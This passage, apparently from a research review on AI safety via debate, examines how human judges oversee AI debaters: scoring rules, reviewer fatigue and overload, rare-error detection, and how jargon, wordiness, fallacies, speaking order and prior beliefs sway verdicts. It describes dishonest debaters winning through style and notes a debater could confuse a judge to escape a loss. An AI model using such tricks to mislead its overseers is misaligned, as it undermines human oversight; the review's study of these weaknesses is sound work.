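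Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round after the first and after any change of mind by the judge. This remedy adds little enough reading to be worth adopting anyway, since a round of their debates averaged about 1,300 characters, which takes about a minute to read.

#### When another round is worth its cost

Their scoring rule, log₂(p) − 0.05t, with p the judge's final probability for the correct answer and t the number of extra rounds, was supposed to discourage early stopping. The logarithm makes honesty the best policy. A judge who is really 80% sure and says so can expect to score

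0.8 log₂(0.8) + 0.2 log₂(0.2) = −0.72.

If the same judge claims to be 95% sure, the expected score falls to −0.92, because the large loss in the one case in five where the judge is wrong outweighs the small gains in the other four.

Suppose this judge is 80% sure that the dam reached full capacity in 1964, and is considering another round. The judge thinks there are two chances in three that the round will raise their confidence to 95%, and one chance in three that it will lower it to 50%. These possibilities average 80%, as they must, because a judge who expected to be more confident after the round should be more confident already. A well-calibrated judge expects to score −0.29 at 95% and −1 at 50%, so the expected score after the round is

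⅔ × (−0.29) + ⅓ × (−1) = −0.52.

The round improves the expected score by 0.20 and costs 0.05, so the judge should continue.

If the debaters have started to repeat themselves, and another round would only move the judge to 85% or 75% with equal chances, the expected score rises by about 0.01. That is less than the penalty for another round, so the judge should stop. Above roughly 99.4% confidence, the penalty exceeds the expected gain even from a round that would settle the question for certain.

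On average, a round of human debate moved judges towards the correct answer by 0.09 points, more than the scoring penalty for a round. A round of human consultancy moved them by only 0.01. Some debate judges still stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round, which their scoring formula left out, also deterred these judges. The judges earned an hourly wage, and their scores affected only their place on a leaderboard.

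Overconfidence probably contributed too. In debates between humans, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A judge who is 95% sure expects that knowing the answer for certain would add only 0.29 points to their score, but if they are right 88% of the time, it would add about 0.58. Such judges underestimate what they could gain by reading on. Lowering the penalty for each round would not correct that, but a compulsory extra round does not depend on the judge's own estimate.

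An organiser can also decide after the first verdicts which cases need more time. When people judged finished transcripts in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, they were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the other 35% of verdicts must have been right only about 77% of the time and contained about two-thirds of the errors. Giving those cases another round would use reading time more efficiently than lengthening every debate.

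### Does a second argument overload the judge?

Khan and colleagues also classified the 161 wrong verdicts in their main experiment. They attributed 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates and 11% in consultancies to inattention, such as misreading the debate or missing key evidence. They described the exchange as hard to follow even for an attentive judge in 9% of wrong debate verdicts and 1% of wrong consultancy verdicts. The higher percentages for debates could mean that two arguments are too much for a judge.

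But these are percentages of the errors in each format, and judges made far fewer errors in debates. The figures fit about 57 wrong debate verdicts and 104 wrong consultancy verdicts, from roughly equal numbers of debates and consultancies. Inattention therefore contributed to about 14 errors in debates and 11 in consultancies, or about 3% and 2% of all verdicts. Confusion contributed to about five errors in debates and one in consultancies. That difference might be real, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

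The results from Michael and colleagues follow the same pattern. Inattention appears in 38% of the debates and 20% of the consultancies that their judges got wrong. That is about nine of all 154 debates (6%) and five of all 96 consultancies (5%).

The formats differed most in errors where the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. This happened in about 77 of the 104 wrong consultancy verdicts. A debate largely removes this problem because an opponent can supply the evidence.

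Judges also said debates were easier to judge than consultancies. Twelve of the 16 people Khan and colleagues surveyed preferred debates, and the judges in the other experiment agreed. With a lone consultant, the judge has to imagine the opposing case and think of questions that might reveal it. In a debate, the opponent does this, but the judge has to keep two cases apart. Neither team measured the judges' mental load directly.

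Both teams kept the total amount of text roughly equal, so their results support dividing a fixed number of words between two sides, but do not show that a judge can take in a second argument in addition to a full-length first one. In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, where judges were given arguments as well as the passages, the arguments did not clearly help them.

### How many cases fit into a day

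The number of cases depends first on simple arithmetic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, expresses it as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time that a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' total time. A judge with six hours a day and ten minutes per debate can decide 36 debates, without any breaks. Asking for 60 cuts the time to six minutes each.

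Shorter reviews can make oversight look more productive while it gets worse. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs a month, of which 50 are wrong, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, finding 40 and missing 10. The system then produces 2,000 outputs a month with 100 errors, and the reviewers, who now spend less time on each output, catch only 60%, finding 60 and missing 40. A manager who counts only the errors found sees a 50% improvement, although the number missed has quadrupled.

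Some real-world evidence about time per case comes from patent offices, where promoted examiners have fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research finding that they then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

The organiser can hire more judges or send them fewer cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends automated checks for anything that does not need human judgement, and clear limits on what an AI agent may do without approval. People then see only the decisions that need their judgement. Otherwise, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a stream of approval requests wears reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

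### Rare errors

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes the long-established psychological finding that people watching for a signal are less likely to detect it the longer they watch and the rarer it is. In the classic experiments, the signal appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes these experiments from medical screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on. A debate judge's work is closer to medical screening, because the text also stays in view, but the judge can still miss something by deciding too soon that there is nothing to find.

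People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial luggage images for weapons and tools. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport security found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

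Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

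The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up the search sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. Another explanation is that people respond too quickly. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that people often noticed their mistake just after answering, and caught it if they could correct their last response. Haste may explain errors in quick laboratory tasks better than errors in reading mammograms, but a button that lets judges reopen their last verdict would take almost no effort to add.

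Other remedies have a mixed record. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, and only one increased detection. It was to insert short runs of trials in which targets were common and tell people whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. Larger rewards for finding rare targets helped in the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting extra test cases did no better at finding cancers than having two people read each scan.

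Debate partly avoids the problem of rare errors. When researchers assign one debater the wrong answer, every case contains an error for the judge to find. Rarity is still a problem when an organiser uses debate to check a system that is usually right. If one debater always defends the system's answer, and that answer is right 98 times in 100, the judge can score well by voting for that side without reading the arguments. The organiser can prevent this by hiding which answer came from the system. These experiments used images, so it is uncertain how strongly rarity affects people who read arguments.

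### Fatigue and the parole judges

In the best-known study of fatigue in professional judging, published in 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 parole rulings by eight judges in Israel. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

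In the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they allowed for this. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that ordinary planning could produce much of the decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will give mostly unfavourable rulings then.

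The study is therefore poor evidence for how fast judges tire, and an organiser should not base session length on it. Software could avoid the problem by putting debates in random order, without letting judges see or skip the next case. Any change in accuracy over a session would then have to come from the judges rather than the cases.

### People who review AI output in bulk

Reviewers of AI-written code already face this kind of workload. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They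 argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

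Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since reviewers who trusted the agents more could still have inspected the code just as closely. But the agents may have improved, and better code leaves less to comment on. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. The median time before a review arrived also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because the queue was longer rather than because reviewers read more carefully.

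The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could measure quality because the researchers planted the defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. Still, an organiser should not expect one visible failure to keep judges alert all day.

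### Signs of overload

An organiser can detect many of these problems from records that the judging software already keeps. Each sign of a problem has an innocent explanation too, so the organiser should review the judge's cases before imposing any penalty.

| Sign | How to measure it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge finishes faster than anyone can read | Words in the transcript divided by time; 900 words in two minutes is 450 a minute | One quotation settled the matter |
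| The judge speeds up during the day | Time per case against that judge's own average | Practice, or easier cases |
| The judge stops after one round or just after changing sides | Confidence recorded after every round | The new evidence was decisive |
| The judge gives a long run of identical verdicts | Consecutive approvals, or votes for the same side | The system was right each time |
| The judge's reasons and questions become shorter | Words written per case | There was less to criticise |
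| The judge misses more planted errors | Accuracy on cases with known answers, early and late in a session | The later cases were harder |

Publishers of educational tests already use several of these measures. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) describes a system for checking AI-written exam questions. The system tracks each reviewer's speed, mixes in questions with known ratings, and lets managers retrain reviewers who pass everything. For code review, Yu and colleagues propose a second inspection after a long run of approvals, and rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much AI-written work.

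Some obvious measures of how carefully people are checking work badly. In the coding experiment, people were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. Heart rate, breathing and eye movements did not reliably separate the two groups. Constant typing was not a sign of care either. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% for those who missed it. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when the researchers compared each rating with others from the same person.

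Planted cases give the most direct evidence, but an organiser needs many of them. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 75% requires about 100 verdicts on planted cases from early in the session and 100 from late in it. A single judge would take months to give that many without becoming suspicious. Ten judges could do it in ten working days if each received one planted case in the first hour of the day and one in the last.

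## Keeping style, speaking order and prior belief from deciding the verdict

A judge with enough time can still decide a debate on something other than the evidence. In the debate over when the dam's turbines reached full power, the 1962 side might win because it wrote in confident engineering language, because it spoke first, or because the judge already thought the dam was finished by then. Two experiments with human judges measured how much such factors affect verdicts in AI debates, but there is much less evidence on how to prevent these effects.

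### Four styles of argument

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate four short detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit. The other accused an innocent person, chosen because readers of the original story had suspected that person most. Each side spoke three times: to set out the facts, to accuse and to rebut. The judges read only the debate, of 600 to 830 words, and not the story.

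The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four styles. They did this equally often for the honest and the dishonest debater, so that a persuasive style would help right and wrong answers alike. This gave 64 rewritten debates, alongside four that were not rewritten.

| Style | What the treated side did | Shift towards it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
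| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts in the opening statements | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two explanations | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal language that added no information | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Wordiness | Wrote at greater length and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

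After exclusions, 369 people recruited online each judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit. Of the 297 who read a treated debate, 174 (58.6%) chose the treated side. If style had no effect, about half would have done so, which makes the shift 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect by itself. Detecting a shift of this size for one style would take about 125 judges with the first speaker treated and 125 with the second, and the researchers had about 37 of each, so they could conclude that style mattered but couldn't tell which style mattered most.

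The study behind the main result was well designed. Liu and colleagues registered their hypothesis in advance, and each person gave only one verdict. For every story, each side was treated equally often, so differences in difficulty between stories can't explain the shift.

#### What the 8.6 points measure

The figure describes rewrites that had already swayed at least one language model, not ordinary jargon or wordiness. Before the human study, six models judged every rewritten debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one moved towards the treated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This selection makes the experiment more like the real danger, a debater trained to win, though such a debater would practise on its actual judges.

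The opponent also had no chance to respond to the style. Liu and colleagues left the other side's statements unchanged from the untreated debate, so nobody told the judge that an argument rested on a false choice or that a technical phrase meant nothing. Pointing out such flaws is the second debater's job. The experiment measures how much style matters when the opponent doesn't respond to it, and the effect could be smaller if the opponent could object.

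Wordiness, which had the largest estimate, is also partly a matter of content. The wordier versions included an extra reason, and a judge may sensibly give that some weight.

Most importantly, these judges had little else to base a verdict on. They were right about 52% of the time overall and about 51% of the time in the untreated debates, which is no better than chance. The 107 people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Style probably matters most when the arguments leave a judge undecided. In the debates about hidden stories, where an honest debater could often quote a decisive sentence, a little jargon might have changed few verdicts.

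Oddly, the treatment appeared to help only the side that spoke second. In untreated debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker had the treatment and 49.7% when the second speaker had it. The difference between the two sides may be due to chance, because only 72 people judged untreated debates and the 70.8% could be off by ten points in either direction.

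#### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. In treated debates, 55% said they had noticed bias, but so did 49% in untreated debates. Only 30% correctly named the treated side, and only 11% correctly named the style.

Judges who correctly named the treated side had chosen it less often than other judges, 48% against 63%. But they were asked after the verdict, and someone who has just voted against a side may be readier to call it biased, so the difference doesn't show that noticing a trick protects people from it. Judges who named the treated side were also no more accurate about the culprit (52% against 51%), and those who said they were familiar with the style chose the treated side just as often as others. An organiser has little reason to expect a page of warnings about rhetorical tricks to help.

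### Speaking order

Judges in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect, but their design can't establish one because they fixed the order within each story. The honest debater always spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, and always second in the stories about a briefcase and a school trophy. Differences between these two pairs of stories could therefore explain the gap, however many judges took part.

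Accuracy can differ between stories by as much as the supposed effect of speaking order, even when the order is the same. Among the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. The honest debater spoke second in both the trophy and the briefcase debates, yet accuracy in those two differed by 22 points. If order made no difference and the researchers had assigned it at random, there would still have been a one-in-six chance that the honest debater spoke first in both of the easiest stories.

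However, on the untreated debates, the six model judges did better on the trophy and briefcase stories, with eight correct verdicts out of 12 compared with five out of 12 for the other two stories. If people also found the trophy and briefcase stories easier, order would be a better explanation for their poor results. But different stories may be difficult for people and models, and 12 verdicts are very few. An order effect may well exist, but this experiment doesn't show how large it is.

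### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used COVID-19 and climate change as its topics because, unlike an invented necklace, they are subjects on which people already have opinions. For the COVID-19 part, the researchers recruited 68 Americans. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

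The judges decided whether factual claims were true, for example that talking can release droplets small enough to hang in the air for 8 to 14 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate, or one side in a consultancy, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting about 11 minutes. The judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each one.

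| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, judges' final accuracy was 70.1% with debate and 60.0% with consultancy. The researchers report that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the COVID-19 and climate claims.

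Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues write that it helped mainstream judges most, since its lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among them and only 4.7 among sceptics, a difference that could be chance. But the lead differs because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one gave in six times out of ten, compared with four times out of ten for sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust a fluent AI adviser, which helps when the adviser is wrong.

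Judges' changes of mind show the same thing. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, while sceptics' changes of mind hardly differed between the two formats.

Debate was better at keeping confident judges from abandoning right answers than at getting them to correct wrong ones. Among judges who began at least 70% confident, those who were right abandoned their answer in 13% of debates and 27% of consultancies. Those who were wrong corrected themselves in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, though this difference may be due to chance.

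Debate also made the judges' confidence ratings slightly more accurate. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debates and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancies. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after talking to a consultant.

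#### Two problems with the comparison

All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Both groups started at nearly the same accuracy, but careful people may gain more from any discussion, so some of debate's ten-point lead may be due to differences between the judges.

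The other problem is that the judges' beliefs barely affected their first answers, with sceptics starting only two to four points behind mainstream judges. Many of the claims were about details that neither outlook settles, such as whether men or women have more antibodies after infection. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the false statements were designed to fit a false belief, and judges who held that belief started far behind. The COVID-19 results are therefore fairly good evidence that debate helps on a contested subject, but weaker evidence that it can overcome a belief that favours the wrong answer.

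### Why belief counts for more when checking is slow

Belief-driven evaluation means rating a piece of evidence by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. This is sometimes reasonable. An engineer who knows how long tunnel repairs take, for example, is right to want stronger evidence for a surprising claim than for an ordinary one. It does harm when the judge could check how good the evidence is but relies on the belief instead.

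Suppose a judge starts out 80% sure of 1962, the wrong answer, which means odds of 4 to 1. The honest debater quotes the engineer's letter about turbines at two-thirds load. If the judge checks the letter in context and concludes that such a letter is ten times as likely to exist if 1964 is right as if 1962 is, the odds become 4 to 10, and confidence in 1962 falls to 29%. If the judge doesn't check, and assumes that a clever debater could always find something similar, the judge might put that ratio at only 1.5. The odds then become 4 to 1.5, and the judge is still 73% sure of 1962.

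A judge is more likely to check a claim when checking is quick and the judge is unsure of the verdict. Suppose a check would settle the question, and the judge would work for 30 minutes to avoid a wrong verdict. A judge who is 60% sure sees a 40% chance that the check will reverse the verdict, so it is worth up to 12 minutes. For a judge who is 95% sure, it is worth only a minute and a half. Only the less certain judge will check if finding and reading the right pages takes three minutes, but both will if one click brings up the passage and reading it takes 20 seconds.

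So as checking becomes slower, the most confident judges give it up first, including those who are confidently wrong. Mental load should have a similar effect, as it did in De Neys's experiment with syllogisms. Neither Liu's nor Rahman's experiment varied how hard it was to check, so this is still a prediction for debates. An organiser could test it by giving half the judges quick access to the source and comparing how often each group abandons a wrong first answer.

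### Remedies that experiments have tested

Adding an opponent is one tested remedy, with the results and weaknesses just described. Another is marking the relevant passages, which helped the hurried judges in the single-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues and is probably the simplest way to make checking easier.

Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges towards physical evidence. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), and the others 46% (86 of 186). This is a correlation, and it comes from one story, the necklace, where 29 of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. On the quarterback story, judges who relied on physical evidence did worse than the rest, 63% against 76%. These were the two easiest stories, and they account for 53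 of the 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence.

In the necklace story, the thief wore pointed heels, which left dents in a thick carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who mentioned the dents were usually right because they had found the clue that gave the thief away. Telling judges in advance to look for physical evidence might just as easily have drawn their attention to the colonel's pockets. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges from the influence of style. In treated debates, 31 of the 45 who relied on it chose the treated side.

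### Safeguards whose effect is unknown

Researchers have built other safeguards into their experiments without testing what each contributes. The most important is the verified quotation. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used it, but neither team ran a version without it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the AI debaters quoted less than half as densely as the human ones, and judges were less accurate when the debaters were AIs. This is only weak evidence that quotations help, because the difference in accuracy could be due to chance and the AI debaters had other faults.

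Verifying a quotation also shows only that the source contains the words. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters both reliable web pages and ones that spread misinformation, so a debater could defend a false claim with a genuine quotation. Verification is most useful when both sides must quote from a fixed set of documents that the organiser trusts, such as the dam company's archive.

Most of the human studies used equal length limits to control wordiness. These limits stop one side from writing twice as much as the other, but a side can still pack in more reasons unless the organiser also limits the number of supporting claims, as Barnes and colleagues did. Length limits also do nothing about jargon, which may even become more attractive when space is short.

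### Remedies that are still proposals

#### Swapping the order

The organiser shows each debate to some judges with one side first and to others with that side second, so that errors due to order don't favour the same debater every time. This matters when verdicts train the system. The organiser can also mark a case for review when two judges who read opposite orders disagree. Varying the order doesn't make any single judge more accurate. If order explained the gap between 63% and 41%, an even mixture of the two orders would give 52%. If the arguments appear side by side on the screen, the organiser should swap left and right as well.

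#### Checklists

The best-known case for guarding against these influences comes from the courts. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, argue that trial judges mostly decide by intuition but sometimes override it by deliberating. They gave judges a three-question reasoning test that tempts people into quick wrong answers. According to ABA Journal's *Judges They're Just Like Us*, the judges did about as well as other educated people, with 15% getting all three questions right and 31% getting all three wrong.

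The more useful evidence concerns hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once you know it. In one experiment, judges read about a case, learned how the appeal had ended, and said which of three outcomes had been most likely. Of those who learned that the appeal court had upheld the decision, 81.5% chose that outcome, compared with 28% to 40% of those who were told of a different one.

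In another experiment, judges considered a case in which a police officer thought he smelled drugs near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search it. Others learned that the officer had searched without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a murder weapon, and decided whether the court could use this evidence. Knowing what was in the car made almost no difference. In the first group, 23.9% thought the officer had sufficient grounds, compared with 27.7% in the second.

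Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on searches made the judges work through the question step by step. They admit that the two tasks also differed in that judges made a prediction in one and a ruling in the other. They propose scripts, checklists and multifactor tests to bring the same discipline to other decisions. For AI debates, Liu and colleagues propose that judges rate the supporting evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. Neither group has tested its proposals.

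A checklist for the dam debate might ask which document states the load on the turbines, whether it covers all of them, and whether the other side has answered it. These questions are better than asking whether each argument is "well supported", because a judge can say yes to that just because of the argument's style. Filling in the checklist takes time, so a trial should give judges without one just as long.

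#### Hiding the system's own answer

To keep judges from deferring to the system's answer, the organiser would have to label the answers at random, have the same model argue for both, and remove phrases such as "my original answer". The quality of the arguments may still reveal which answer the system prefers, as GPT-4's weak defences of wrong answers probably would have. The organiser could not prevent this without hiding the arguments too.

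An organiser can test several of these proposals on the same judges. For each verdict, the organiser independently randomises the speaking order, whether the judge gets a checklist, and whether the judge has quick access to the source. With 800 verdicts, each comparison has about 400 per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. At ten minutes per verdict, the judging takes about 133 hours.

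## Choosing judges and combining their verdicts

An organiser can look for people who judge better than average and have several people judge the same debate. There is little evidence on how to find better judges. The case for using several judges is mostly mathematical, and it is much weaker if they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How much judges differ

In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time, compared with 84% for the whole group. Luck explains some of that difference. The 19 participants averaged about eight debates each, and if every participant had an 84% chance of being right in each debate, about one in four would have got eight out of eight.

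The researchers also fitted a statistical model that separates lasting differences between judges from chance. It implies that an average judge is right in about 86% of human debates, and that roughly two-thirds of judges have an accuracy between 80% and 90%.

Skill seems to have mattered far more when judges questioned GPT-4 as a lone consultant. The same statistical model puts the accuracy of two-thirds of judges in this setting between 52% and 97%, a rough estimate based on only 76 consultancies. Some judges may have learned how to expose GPT-4. One tip from the group's feedback sessions was to ask for a summary of the whole story, which might give away the right answer. In a debate, the opponent does much of the exposing, so it may matter less who the judge is.

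### Selection, practice, pay and subject knowledge

An organiser can select judges by testing them on debates with known answers, but a short test passes lucky candidates as well as good ones. Telling a judge who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, with a 10% chance of error either way, takes about 80 debates and a pass mark of 69. At ten minutes a debate, that is more than 13 hours per candidate. Excluding people who are only guessing takes far fewer debates. With 20 debates and a pass mark of 14, about 6% of guessers pass, compared with 97% of judges whose true accuracy is 84%.

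Asking candidates about their experience is easier still, but it may not identify the more accurate judges. Liu and colleagues asked their judges how much experience they had judging and taking part in debates, and how familiar they were with detective stories. None of these measures was associated with higher accuracy. But the judges did no better than chance overall, so there was little skill for the questions to detect.

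Khan and colleagues chose their judges partly for agreeing with one another. This probably removes careless people, but it also favours people who share the same mistakes, which is a problem if the organiser later combines their verdicts.

The evidence on whether practice helps judges is no better. Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer after every debate and held regular sessions to discuss the ones that went wrong. Every judge received this feedback, so the study could not measure how much it helped. Feedback also requires cases with known answers, and judges who see many cases on one subject are no longer as uninformed as the experiment needs them to be.

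None of the main experiments compared judges paid for accuracy with judges paid a flat rate. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour regardless of their score, and the judges did well. Liu and colleagues offered a bonus for the right answer, and their judges did badly. The tasks were too different to infer much about the effect of pay from these results. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £16.93 an hour to people who read debates and £11.48 to those who questioned a consultant. This difference wasn't based on accuracy, but it is another reason to be cautious when comparing the two groups.

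An organiser who pays for accuracy should reward judges for reporting their confidence honestly as well as for reaching correct verdicts. One way is to pay £1 × (1 − (1 − p)²) on each planted case, where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. Like the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, this rule pays judges the most on average when they report honestly, but it never leaves them owing money.

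The evidence for choosing judges by subject knowledge is somewhat better. In Carro and colleagues' study, 70% of judges who started with the true general belief about the topic chose the correct narrow statement after reading a debate, compared with 44% of those who started with the false belief. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the false narrow statements were designed to fit the false belief. Still, a short quiz on undisputed basics would be an easy way to choose between candidates. A judge's general outlook may be less informative. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 sceptics finished only two points behind mainstream judges after debates.

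Human experts may disagree about questions such as how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues, who give this example, expect some disagreements of this kind even after an oversight method has broken a larger problem into parts. If so, the organiser needs to ask several experts, because one expert's verdict would not show the disagreement.

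### Acting only on confident verdicts

Carro and colleagues tested whether judges' confidence could identify the verdicts worth trusting. They pooled verdicts from people who had read debates and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, which made up 27.6% of the total. These percentages are consistent with 45 correct verdicts out of 60, so the true accuracy of such confident verdicts could be from about 63% to 84%.

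Lowering the threshold to 75 reduced accuracy only to 74.0%. An organiser would probably prefer the lower threshold, because it keeps at least as many cases and possibly many more.

Judges' confidence was also a good guide to their accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, but Liu and colleagues found no meaningful relation between the two. Confidence can separate good verdicts from bad ones only if judges can tell when they have found real evidence, and a persuasive style may make them feel just as confident. An organiser should therefore check that confidence tracks accuracy on similar planted cases before relying on it.

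#### The cases set aside

Filtering does not improve the answers to the cases it removes. Out of 1,000 cases, the threshold of 85 would keep 276 verdicts, of which 207 would be right. The other 724 verdicts would be right only about 56% of the time. If the organiser acts on those verdicts anyway, overall accuracy stays at 61.3%. If a slower review decides those cases instead, with 80% accuracy, overall accuracy rises to about 79%.

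The review should give the judge something new, such as another round of debate, the source behind a disputed quotation or a specialist's help. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for panels of AI models, in which the riskiest approvals are then checked against sources. If no further evidence exists, the organiser should record the case as undecided, because defaulting to the AI system's answer would remove oversight from the cases where the judge was unsure.

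When debaters are trained on judges' verdicts, discarding the verdicts that judges are unsure about creates a bad incentive, because a dishonest debater that is about to lose could avoid the loss by confusing the judge. Reviewing those cases and rewarding the debaters according to the result would weaken this incentive.

### Majority voting

The standard argument for using several judges is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. Suppose that each of n judges is right with probability p, that n is odd, and that one judge's mistakes tell you nothing about another's. The majority is then right with probability

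P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum covers every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. With five judges who are each right 70% of the time, there is a 30.9% chance that exactly three are right, 36.0% that four are and 16.8% that all five are. The majority is therefore right 83.7% of the time.

If each judge's chance of being right (p) is above 50%, adding judges can bring the majority's chance of being right (P) as close to 100% as the organiser likes, but this takes many judges if p is only slightly above 50%. A majority of five judges who are each right 58% of the time, about the rate in Carro and colleagues' debates, is right only 65% of the time, and reaching 84% takes nearly 40 such judges. If p is below 50%, the majority is right less often than a single judge. With five judges who are each right 44% of the time, like those with a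 false general belief, the majority is right only 39% of the time.

#### Judges of unequal skill

A simple majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge in the group. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) considers five people with accuracies of 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90%. Their majority is right 82% of the time, so the organiser would do better to listen only to the best judge.

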